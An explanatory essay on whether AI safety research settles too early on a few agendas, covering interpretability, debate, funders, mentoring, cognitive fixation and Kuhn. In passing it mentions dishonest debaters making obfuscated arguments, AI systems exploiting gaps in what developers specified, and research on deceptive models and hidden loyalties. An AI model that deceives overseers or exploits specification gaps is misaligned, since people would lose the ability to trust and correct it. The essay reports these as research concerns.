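# Premature convergence on one AI safety research agenda, and whether structured dissent prevents it

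## How research agendas are chosen, and what it means to settle too early

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm as they grow more capable. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of building systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers have not generally agreed on a method for doing this, and they have limited money, staff and time, so they have to choose which approaches to work on. Premature convergence happens when a research community settles on one approach before anyone has tested the alternatives well enough to justify dropping them. Some researchers think this is already happening in AI safety. A commonly proposed remedy is structured dissent, which means giving someone the job of disagreeing.

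### What a research agenda is

A research agenda is a programme of work based on a shared view of the problem and the kind of method that could solve it. The borders between agendas are loose. *Methodology*, from a review of technical AI safety work in the year to November 2025, describes sorting papers into about 70 agendas by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some agendas, such as the work on "circuits" at the AI company Anthropic, have a clear centre. Others have no leader, and the people working on them may not think of themselves as having an agenda.

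Mechanistic interpretability is one of the best-known AI safety research agendas. A neural network is a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are right, and nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. Interpretability researchers try to reverse engineer that procedure. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out their working assumptions: a network encodes intermediate variables, or "features", in its internal activity; successive layers combine features into structured "circuits"; and the circuits together carry out algorithms that a person could understand. If these assumptions are right, researchers could look for a dangerous goal inside a model without waiting for it to behave dangerously.

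The same paper names some narrower assumptions, any of which could fail for some networks:

- features correspond to directions in the space of the network's activity;
- features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network;
- each one matters for only a small fraction of inputs;
- complex computations come from combining simpler modules.

Researchers at several organizations share the agenda. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has coauthors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits and several universities.

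A quite different agenda starts from the limits of human judgment. Developers often train AI systems on human ratings, which stops working once the answers become too hard for people to rate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game to get round this. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first says the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in this single line of argument, without surveying every destination.

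The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. "AI Safety via Debate" supports this claim with an analogy from complexity theory, in which the judge can do only a polynomial amount of work, meaning work that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can check answers to problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. With an opponent, the first debater wins only if there is some statement *x* such that the judge still says yes for every reply *y*. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every", and with polynomially many rounds and perfect play, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The paper presents this only as an analogy. In its one, small experiment, debaters revealed a few pixels of a handwritten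 digit to a simple classifier, and debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else must hold. Training has to explore well enough that a system cannot hide good strategies from it, neither side may be able to win with an argument whose flaw is too hard for anyone to find, and the human judgments on which the debate rests have to be reliable enough. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong case for safety on this basis. The experimental record is also mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, picked topics on which roughly half the judges began with a false belief. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single adviser argue one side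 did not help. That is a real gain, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, although Claude's decline may be due to chance.

The basic argument for having more than one agenda is that they can fail for different reasons. If networks turn out to have no humanly readable structure, reverse engineering would probably fail, but debate could still work because it places no restriction on what goes on inside the debaters. Debate would probably fail if people reliably fall for clever falsehoods, which would not be a problem for reverse engineering.

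### Who chooses

Researchers choose their own agendas, up to a point. Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, to alignment. He is now a founder of Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 and plans to give a handful of research directors wide freedom over what they study and whom they hire. Its founders say the final set of research areas will depend on which directors join.

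Most researchers have less freedom than that to choose an agenda, because they work for an employer. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems on which it could measure progress with today's models, and called on researchers elsewhere to do the same. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew on a case at Anthropic in which a simple way of steering a model's internal activity had worked better than complex methods.

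Laboratories also influence outside researchers in less visible ways. Anthropic has published *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions*, a list of questions it would like others to take up. OpenAI has put $7.5 million into an outside fund, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* justifies the funding partly on the grounds that alignment research needs diversity and that some conceptual work can be done outside the leading laboratories.

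Funders influence research agendas by deciding which researchers to support. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. It marked its favourites with a star and topics that would face a high bar with a dagger. The daggered topics included "new moonshots", meaning entirely new agendas for aligning systems far beyond human ability, even though the foundation thought it quite possible that no current approach would be enough for such systems. It also admitted that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew, so people with unfamiliar ideas could apply but were at a disadvantage.

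The foundation has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, whose *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the process took six weeks from the initial conversation. The funder's recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that it also closed an open call for proposals to free staff for strategy work and headhunting. Because only two people must be persuaded, it is easier to fund both unusual and fashionable ideas.

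Governments also fund this work, usually through a more formal process. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications to the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Reviewers scored relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives applicants a choice of two goals: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, or designing systems that do not attempt them.

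Mentors probably have a good deal of influence over what new researchers work on. MATS, a fellowship for people entering the field, divides its places into streams. Each stream belongs to one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, so an agenda without mentors gets no stream. The mentors also rank the applicants they would like to work with. The programme reports that 75% of its fellows from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

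These roles overlap. Geoffrey Irving was the first author of the debate proposal, served as chief scientist at UK AISI while its alignment team ran the fund, and now leads Resolution. This is no criticism of his judgment, and Resolution's plans extend well beyond debate, but the overlap means that a count of institutions may overstate the number of independent opinions behind them.

### When agreement is premature

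Exploration means trying options of unknown value, while exploitation means working on the option that looks best now. The standard illustration is a gambler facing a row of slot machines with different hidden payout rates. A gambler who plays only the machine that has paid best so far wins money but learns nothing more about the others. A research community has the same problem, since a researcher who spends a year studying debate can't spend that year on interpretability.

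A community can settle on the worse of two methods because it has tried each too few times. Suppose method A works half the time, method B works 60% of the time, and the community tries each five times. The chance that A comes out strictly ahead is about 26%. If everybody then moves to A, nobody collects the results that would have revealed the mistake. With a hundred trials of each method, the chance falls to about 7%, but the community has then used the worse method a hundred times.

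A community that settles on the better approach after only five trials has still settled prematurely, and was lucky. Premature agreement is hard to spot at the time because judging it means comparing the agreement with what further testing would have shown, and the community has given up that testing. The favoured approach accumulates results because people work on it. The neglected approaches look weak, and it is difficult to tell whether they are weak or just understaffed.

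Google DeepMind's team, for example, had evidence that simpler methods were working when it changed direction, and acting on such evidence is the purpose of exploitation. The team's own record cannot show whether full reverse engineering would have succeeded with another five years of work, but other researchers might find out. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes a recent split between a pragmatic camp and an ambitious one that still hopes for a full explanatory theory, so the field as a whole has not converged on this point.

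If the ambitious camp keeps going long enough to give its idea a fair test, and people then agree on the result, that would be an example of transient diversity. The term describes a spread of approaches that lasts long enough for each to be tested and then gives way to agreement. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that anything that prolongs this spread improves a group's final solution, though the group takes longer to reach it. The group becomes less likely to stop at a local optimum, a solution better than its near neighbours but worse than something further away. Smaldino and colleagues also note exceptions, mainly problems simple enough to solve by trial and error, and teams whose members want different things.

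Their evidence comes largely from formal models in which everyone can compare two solutions and agree on which is better. Such comparisons are difficult in AI safety. For example, a map of a network's circuits and a judge's accuracy after a debate have no common scale, and neither directly measures whether a future system will be safe. The general principle may well still apply, but it doesn't specify when to stop exploring.

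### Criticising, choosing and producing options

People arguing about dissent often conflate three activities: criticising an option, choosing among options, and producing new options. The history of debate as a safety method helps to separate them. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a case so tangled that neither side can find the flaw. This criticism made debate look worse but did not offer a replacement. Buhl and colleagues build their safety case on a later protocol meant to make such arguments lose, in which one AI breaks a conclusion into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. Inventing that protocol took work beyond making the objection, and it produced a new version of debate, a smaller change than a new agenda.

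UK AISI's reviewers, for their part, were choosing. They could reward innovation, but only among the proposals that people had sent in.

Groups can organise dissent in several ways, which apply to different activities. A devil's advocate is a member assigned to argue against the favoured option, whatever they believe. Authentic dissent comes from someone who actually holds the minority view, and psychologists have tested whether assigned dissent can substitute for it. In dialectical inquiry, one subgroup builds a full rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the group then debates the two plans. A red team assigned to a plan looks for ways the plan could fail, whereas red-teaming a model means attacking an AI system to find its faults. An outside facilitator, who has no stake in any of the competing approaches, runs the group's process for producing and developing ideas.

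The role of devil's advocates and red teams is to criticise. Dialectical inquiry requires people to produce an alternative, though usually just one. A sincere dissenter may already have an alternative. A facilitator's job is to help produce alternatives, and a good facilitator might have no opinion about which idea should win.

People disagree about whether AI safety research settles too early and whether organised dissent helps. Irving told the interviewer Tom Reed that he expects OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all to rely on some mix of character training, methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and a lot of monitoring. Resolution's founders think that most safety research at the laboratories has "collapsed into too few total bets". The opposing view is that time is short and effort spread over weak ideas is wasted. Organised dissent might not help even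 if the field is converging too fast, because a community short of new ideas could get much better at criticising the ones it has and still not produce more.

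## The case that AI safety research settles too early

Resolution's founders and others think that safety research has pursued too few approaches. They argue that nobody yet understands alignment well enough to justify dropping many approaches, and that researchers tend to stop looking for new ones anyway.

### Why a few approaches may not be enough

One argument is that no current approach looks good enough. In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, team lead Adam Shimi wrote that he expected many current approaches to be "productive mistakes", meaning failures that other people can build on. He did not think any of them would fully solve the problem. He also drew on the history of science, where he thought answers to hard questions had often come from bits of evidence gathered by people with very different views of the problem. He cited the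 histories of electrolysis and chemical atomism but did not work through them.

Many researchers seem to share his doubts. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. The respondents generally did not think that the field was on track to solve alignment or that its agendas covered the plausible approaches well. The sample was not neutral. Nearly all the respondents came through a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with alignment researchers, and AE Studio, the company that ran the survey, pursues what it calls neglected approaches.

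The same respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do), and least enthusiastic about theory. Berg and colleagues suspect that people like these areas because progress there is tangible and prestigious, though the ratings can't confirm this. A researcher can consistently think the field is missing something and still prefer to work on its most popular topic, but if everyone reasons that way, the missing work won't get done.

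A more general argument is that safety researchers want to protect people from systems that do not exist yet, so each agenda depends on guesses about what those systems will be like. *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) sorts the field by these guesses. If future systems will resemble present ones, experiments on today's models should teach us a lot. If they won't, theory may be more useful. Researchers also disagree about whether to define a concept such as "harm" directly or have the system learn it from human feedback, and about whether a single unified system is easier to make safe than a collection of separately trained parts that can check one another.

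Krakovna proposed that a line of research is worth having if it helps cover the space of reasonable assumptions, which makes it more likely that "at least some of us will be right". She applied this to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was trying to derive safety from first principles. MIRI's work was controversial, but no other group shared its combination of assumptions, so even a sceptic had reason to want it to continue. For the same reason, she wanted more people to work on modular systems and on less popular learning algorithms.

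Splitting teams between rival assumptions can improve the odds of success even when one assumption is clearly more likely, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose there is a 70% chance that future systems will work one way and a 30% chance they will work another. A team that makes the right assumption has a 20% chance of finding a solution, and a team that makes the wrong one has no chance. If ten teams all adopt the likelier assumption, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 62%. If three of them switch to the unlikely assumption, it rises to about 70%, because those three teams add about 15 percentage points there, compared with only 7 under the likelier assumption.

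The answer depends on diminishing returns. If an agenda needs all ten teams before it produces anything useful, splitting them up would wreck it.

The calculation also assumes that teams with the same assumption succeed or fail independently, which may be too optimistic. People who have read the same introductory texts, learned from the same mentors and argued with the same colleagues will probably overlook some of the same things, so a long list of agendas may offer much less protection than it seems to. Suppose each of ten agendas has a 10% chance of working. If those chances are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one works. Now suppose that all ten depend on a shared belief with a 20% chance of being true, and that each works half the time if it is true. Each agenda still has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least one works is now only about 20%, and adding more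 agendas based on the same belief cannot raise it above 20%.

There is some testimony that people in AI safety defer too much. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them, among other things, what mistakes the field had made. Four said that people do not think enough for themselves, and some said that people are too willing to adopt the views of a few leaders, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom. Ole Jorgensen thought that many people are "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring".

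Eight of the 17 thought the field was too insular. Two of them wanted more contact with academia, and two said that the computer scientists and mathematicians in AI safety undervalue other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield gave the example of believing that everyone can agree on a common-sense set of "human values". She argued that social scientists would say norms emerge from how people interact and keep changing. If she is right, several agendas could share this mistake.

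Four out of 17 is a small share, although McLean did not discuss every topic with every person, so others may have agreed without saying so. McLean also chose people partly for their diversity of opinion. Some of the answers are evidence against uniformity. Seven respondents expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up version of the language models of the time, while four did not, and McLean found more disagreement overall than expected. If everyone were copying the same leaders, they would presumably have agreed more.

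In the survey by Berg and colleagues, most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever people can) within five years, but they believed that most of their colleagues did. Someone who deferred to the field on this question could have been following a consensus that did not exist. Respondents did, however, accurately predict one another's views on how promising different research directions were.

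Geoffrey Irving made a different argument in an October 2025 talk at a conference for experts from other disciplines, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* (2026). Irving estimated that alignment had received only a few thousand person-years of work, most of it on a handful of approaches. He wanted to expand the effort, and "not just by adding more people doing the same things". He argued that because researchers have tried so few angles, a new one may be more likely to transform the field than it would be in a mature discipline.

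Irving drew his examples from theoretical computer science. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, grew out of the realization that some mathematical operations are easy to perform and hard to reverse. That idea made a seemingly impossible problem manageable. A new idea in alignment could do the same, or it could show that some popular approach is fundamentally limited, which would also be worth knowing. But these examples are selected successes. The question of whether P equals NP, from the same discipline, remains unsolved after about fifty years of new approaches. Irving's argument is a reason to try more approaches, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many attempts a breakthrough would take.

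Irving also said he did not know what kind of problem alignment is, and described two extremes. In "Adversaria", training produces capable systems that exploit any gap between what developers specified and what they meant. A defence then has to withstand the worst case, and a partial solution may do harm by creating false confidence. In "Basinland", a system that starts out close to good behaviour tends to move the rest of the way during training, so developers can combine several partial solutions. Research that is valuable in one of these worlds could be nearly useless in the other. Krakovna's argument is the same, except that her uncertainty is about the design of future systems rather than the nature of the problem. Irving reaches a similar conclusion, that it is best to support many different approaches, as the Alignment Project does, and to put extra value on methods that would help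 in either world.

### Why individual researchers stop looking

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued that people facing complex problems usually stop searching once they find a solution that is good enough. He called this satisficing. It is often sensible, since searching takes time and the best solution may be out of reach. A researcher who has found a workable agenda may reasonably spend the next five years on it.

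People can also stop looking without noticing. In the Einstellung effect, a familiar idea comes to mind immediately and keeps people from finding a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives the example of measuring exactly 100 units with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. Luchins let people practise one method on several problems, then gave them a similar-looking problem on which it failed but a shorter method worked. Many of them said it couldn't be solved, while a control group that hadn't practised solved it quickly.

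Expertise doesn't remove the effect. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes an experiment in which strong chess players had to find the shortest route to checkmate in a position that had two. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every good player knows, and the other was less familiar but took only three moves. All the players quickly noticed the smothered mate, then said they were looking for something shorter.

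Half of the International Masters found the three-move mate, compared with 18% of Masters, the next level down, and none of the Candidate Masters. When the researchers moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, every player who had failed found the three-move mate.

To measure how much the familiar idea had hindered players, Bilalić and colleagues gave the altered position to weaker, Class A players who had not seen the original. Class A players are three standard deviations below International Masters in skill and would almost never win a game against one. Yet 63% of them found the short mate, compared with 50% of the International Masters whose position also allowed the smothered mate.

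A second experiment, which tracked the eyes of a new group of Candidate Masters, helps explain why. Like the first group, these players said they were searching for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter solution. Bilalić and colleagues think the first idea steers attention towards whatever fits it, so people sincerely believe they are keeping an open mind.

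Experts seem to abandon a familiar idea quickly if it is bad, but can get stuck on one that works fairly well. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave 17 expert and 17 novice players four problems, each with a tempting familiar move. In one problem that move was good but not the best, and eight experts and eight novices chose it. In the other three it was a blunder, and no expert chose it. The result needs some caution because only one problem had a good familiar move. In research, the risk would be an agenda that keeps producing real results while a better one goes unexplored.

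These experiments show the effect in individuals, and extending it to a research field is an argument by analogy. The chess players worked alone, for minutes, on problems with known answers. Researchers have years, and a colleague who started from a different idea might notice what they missed. Colleagues offer less protection when their starting points are similar, so shared training could give a whole field the same blind spot.

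### How institutions can narrow the search

Shimi thought the usual way of training researchers does this. He focused on conceptual researchers, who work on how to frame the alignment problem, because he thought most new approaches came from them. Almost every attempt to train more of them relied on mentors with established agendas. Mentors bring obvious benefits, but newcomers also absorb their picture of the problem and then find it hard to explore something very different. A newcomer who tries to avoid this by working alone gets almost no feedback. Shimi's own answer was an incubator called Refine, which ran a single cohort. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that the organizers then decided against planning another.

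The streams at MATS, each with its own mentors and agenda, fit Shimi's description. But showing that mentoring narrows research would require comparing mentored newcomers with similar people who had no mentor, and Shimi doesn't do this. Mentored researchers might resemble their mentors because they chose mentors they already agreed with.

A second pressure is the need to produce results. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his example, a newcomer named Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't rely on their own instruments to check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob, another newcomer, works on debate, gets some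 small but tangible results, and stays. Funders can see Bob's output, but it is very hard for them to tell whether it makes anyone safer. If this happens to enough people, most of the field ends up working on tractable problems, whether or not those are the important ones.

Researchers can settle on an agenda too early without being lazy or dishonest. Wentworth's less charitable explanation is that people often notice the hard part of a problem, don't know how to begin, and turn to something easier. They justify this later, perhaps by saying that the easier version will help a little or that future AI systems will solve the rest.

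Alice and Bob are invented, and Wentworth gives no data on who leaves the field or why. He also assumes that most researchers are looking in the wrong place, and refers readers to other essays for the argument. One critic replied on LessWrong that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritization, because it is reasonable to work where progress is possible. Wentworth's model allows for this, since he accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones. The selection pressure he describes is plausible, but it would operate in much the same way in a healthy field.

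Shared funders could narrow the search further. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes a field in which funders, nonprofits and laboratories are unusually close. Many of the funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has hired from the leading laboratories and from organizations in the funders' circle. The article warns that people who live and work in the same few places may form a bubble where "groupthink may be mistaken for truth".

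Closeness persists partly because it has practical advantages. Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants for a new research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows, because he has to check a stranger from scratch. Each such decision is reasonable, but together they favour insiders. Krakovna had suggested that funders limit the influence of their own tastes by screening proposals for quality, then choosing among the good ones by lottery.

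Transformer's main example of a fashion is mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle language, complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. But Google DeepMind's team announced its move away from ambitious reverse engineering in the same week the article appeared, so at least one major laboratory was giving up part of the agenda whose dominance critics were complaining about.

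The article documents the social and financial ties well, but its evidence that those ties cause researchers to choose similar agendas is much weaker, because researchers might also converge on interpretability after looking at the evidence separately. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. That funding makes the article harder to dismiss as an outsider's grudge, but it is also another example of the closeness the article describes.

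Laboratories have their own incentives to settle on an agenda. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and needs a safety strategy. One expert says that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Another has a theory that, loosely interpreted, permits racing, and the executive adopts it. This example is also hypothetical, but Transformer has direct testimony about a related pressure. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers before publication, and said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a result would look. This affected which projects people were willing to start, the former employee said, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper that may never be published. One person's account can establish that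 this happened, but not how often.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Biomedicine offers better evidence that established researchers can keep new approaches out of a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. For each scientist, they used an algorithm that compares keywords, titles and abstracts to find papers on the same topics as the scientist's recent work. This gave them a set of small subfields, which they compared with similar ones whose leading scientist had not died.

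After a scientist died, the number of papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%, and within five years this had offset the collaborators' decline. The rise was largest, at about 38%, among papers that later ranked in the top 1% by citations.

Most of the new authors came from other fields, and few had been rivals of the dead scientist. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign of these changes in the years before the deaths, and the increase followed both sudden and expected deaths. This is fairly strong evidence that a star's presence discourages outsiders.

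It is less clear how stars keep outsiders away. Few had formal power over rivals' grants or papers, as only three of the 452 had sat on a funding panel of the US National Institutes of Health in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Most outsiders seem to have stayed away by choice. The increase in outsiders' work after a star's death was larger when the star was more eminent, and it tended to be smaller where former collaborators held influential positions or the subfield was close-knit. Azoulay and colleagues warn that these comparisons show only correlations, and some of the differences could easily be due to chance. If outsiders do stay away by choice, a field can lose approaches that nobody rejected, and a funder who checked its declined applications for bias would not find them because their proponents never applied.

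The study does not show that science would be better off without its stars. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in the subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere, and it rarely overturned what the subfield already believed. Azoulay and colleagues also doubt that their findings apply to research that needs expensive equipment or takes place in companies, and a good deal of AI safety research does both. They add that gatekeeping may help a young field by giving people time to build on shared assumptions and methods. If so, Irving's few thousand person-years could also be a reason for AI safety researchers to stay with a few approaches for longer.

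## The case for concentrating on the approaches that look best

A researcher can accept that nobody has solved alignment and still think the field should back fewer approaches. If experts agree on a direction, it may be because that direction is promising. New agendas also take years to develop, and the people who might start them may do more good by joining work that is already going well.

### When agreement counts as evidence

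John Wentworth, whose streetlight essay criticised the field for crowding around easy problems, also finds some agreement among researchers encouraging. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano were all working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where the concepts people use to describe the world come from. He called this "convergent evolution" because the three had started in very different places. Wentworth came from biology and economics, where he had already met obstacles he expected to recur in AI. He thought people who stay in the field longer tend to converge because it takes time to see which obstacles stand in the way of every solution.

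A rough calculation shows how much evidence such agreement could provide. Suppose a research direction has a 10% chance of being good, and a researcher is four times as likely to choose it if it is good than if it isn't. One researcher's choice raises the chance to about 31%, and three independent choices raise it to about 88%. If two of the three researchers copied the third, the chance stays at 31%.

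Researchers who reach the same view without copying each other are still not independent if the same thing could mislead them all. Shared readings and mentors, which can make agendas fail together, therefore also weaken the evidence from agreement. Wentworth conceded that he was not fully independent. He had read a well-known series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky at college, followed MIRI's work for years and attended its summer programme in 2019. He added that many people with as much exposure to MIRI, including some of its employees, had not reached similar views.

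That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks MIRI simply gave him his opinions. But it also weakens the argument from convergence, because people who studied the same material and reached different conclusions are evidence too. Wentworth suspected most of them had not yet thought far enough ahead. He may be right, but anyone who counts agreement as evidence and attributes disagreement to inexperience will find support for their view whatever other people conclude.

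Researchers can also independently reach the same answer for a bad reason. The chess players, for example, all found the smothered mate without help, and it wasn't the shortest solution. If easy dead ends attract researchers as strongly as good directions do, we can't tell from even a hundred independent choices which kind of direction they have found. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* explains the popularity of agendas he dislikes in this sort of way. He can consistently trust his own group's agreement and distrust agreement on those agendas only if he has separate grounds for thinking that his group chose its problem for its importance.

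### Kuhn's argument for a shared framework

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, had a different reason for wanting researchers to work along the same lines. In 1959 he spoke at a University of Utah conference on identifying scientific talent. According to *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves*, the usual view there was that creative scientists clear their minds of prejudice and think divergently. Kuhn argued that science needs convergent thinking just as much, in a talk that later became a chapter of his book *The Essential Tension*.

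Kuhn argued that researchers who share a framework agree on which questions matter and what a good answer looks like, so they can stop arguing about foundations and spend years on narrow, difficult problems. This detailed work gives them precise expectations, which they need in order to notice when something has gone wrong. His example was the study of light. Before Newton, rival schools disagreed about what light was, each writer had to start again from the foundations, and the subject advanced slowly. Once researchers shared a theory, they could build on one another's results, and eventually they found the problems that overturned it.

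The tension in Kuhn's title is between tradition and innovation. He thought the people most likely to overturn a tradition were those trained deeply in it, so a successful scientist had to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast. He added that, strictly speaking, the professional group needs both qualities rather than each scientist, so some members can specialise in one or the other.

Kuhn was describing mature sciences, and alignment probably isn't one. In the AXRP interview Wentworth said that researchers didn't yet know which questions to ask. He hoped the field would have a proper framework within five to ten years, and was trying to supply its foundations. By December 2024 he considered that hope "basically dead", because the framework that was forming centered on the easy problems. If he is right, the field would get the discipline of a shared framework without much of the benefit.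 One reviewer of his essay, however, thought alignment should be seen as a field for developing deep scientific understanding rather than for solving one big problem. Kuhn's argument fits that aim better, since researchers who want to understand neural networks can study them in depth before anyone knows exactly which questions matter for safety.

Kuhn's picture may no longer fit how scientists work. Wray (2024) points out in *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* that Kuhn assumed individuals did science within isolated disciplines. AI safety researchers often work in teams and borrow from several disciplines, so they have more ways to combine depth with variety than a lone physicist had. Kuhn gives a good reason for some people to stay with a framework for a long time, but much less reason for a whole field to share one before any has proved itself.

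### Whether a new agenda could mature in time

Research that develops new ways of thinking about AI safety may take too long to be useful before powerful AI arrives. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues for MATS, draws on 31 interviews with researchers, funders and others in the field. It distinguishes "Connectors", who do this kind of research, from "Iterators", who run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Connectors usually need a long time to produce anything useful because they first have to absorb many different views of the problem.

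Suppose a new agenda needs six years to produce a usable method and an established one needs two. Suppose also that dangerous AI has an even chance of arriving within four years, with a constant yearly risk. The new agenda then has about a 35% chance of being ready in time, against 71% for the established one. To be worth the same effort, the new agenda has to be twice as likely to work once it is ready. If dangerous AI instead has an even chance of arriving within 12 years, the figures are 71% and 89%, and the new agenda needs to be only about 26% more likely to work.

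Short timelines make new agendas less attractive, because their methods may arrive too late, but don't rule them out. The argument for favoring established agendas also assumes that one of them might work, since having a method early doesn't help if it fails.

In the discussion of *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, a 2023 post that used MATS's earlier name, the letter's writer put the best number of conceptual approaches to alignment at five to seven, or even fewer, given limited resources and short timelines. The writer wanted developers to combine several approaches, and thought that more than three or four would cover nearly all the complexity of human values. The writer gave no calculation for these figures in the discussion. One MATS organiser replied that there was some chance the field needed radically new methods. Formal models give the writer's view some general support,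 since in some of them a community can stay diverse for too long, but they don't establish whether seven is the right number for alignment.

AI may shorten the time a new agenda needs. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experimental work. If a Connector can hand experiments to AI agents, a new agenda might take two years instead of six. Researchers have begun to test this with automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and report alignment experiments with little human direction. The same tools would also speed up established agendas, so their effect on the choice between new and established agendas depends on which they speed up more.

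### Whether the field is short of labour or ideas

Some researchers at AI labs think there are more good safety projects than people to do them. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, made this case in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). He said that safety work used to be mostly theorising, with little feedback, but that there are now many well-defined projects and people can usually tell whether they have succeeded. He listed 39, including training deceptive models to study deception and finding ways to stop anyone from secretly building loyalties into a model. He acknowledges that he has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife is a cofounder and its president.

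Interviews by yams and colleagues support his view of how much work is waiting. Safety teams at the leading laboratories had a large backlog of experiments, plus questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments, and were keenest to hire experienced Iterators. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals in a few existing directions to "a profusion of speculative new agendas". One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another big thinker, replied that there were many "idea guys" around and that a lot of their ideas were not very good. In a later reply to a reader, yams and colleagues said that many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, ten managers and only one or two Connectors.

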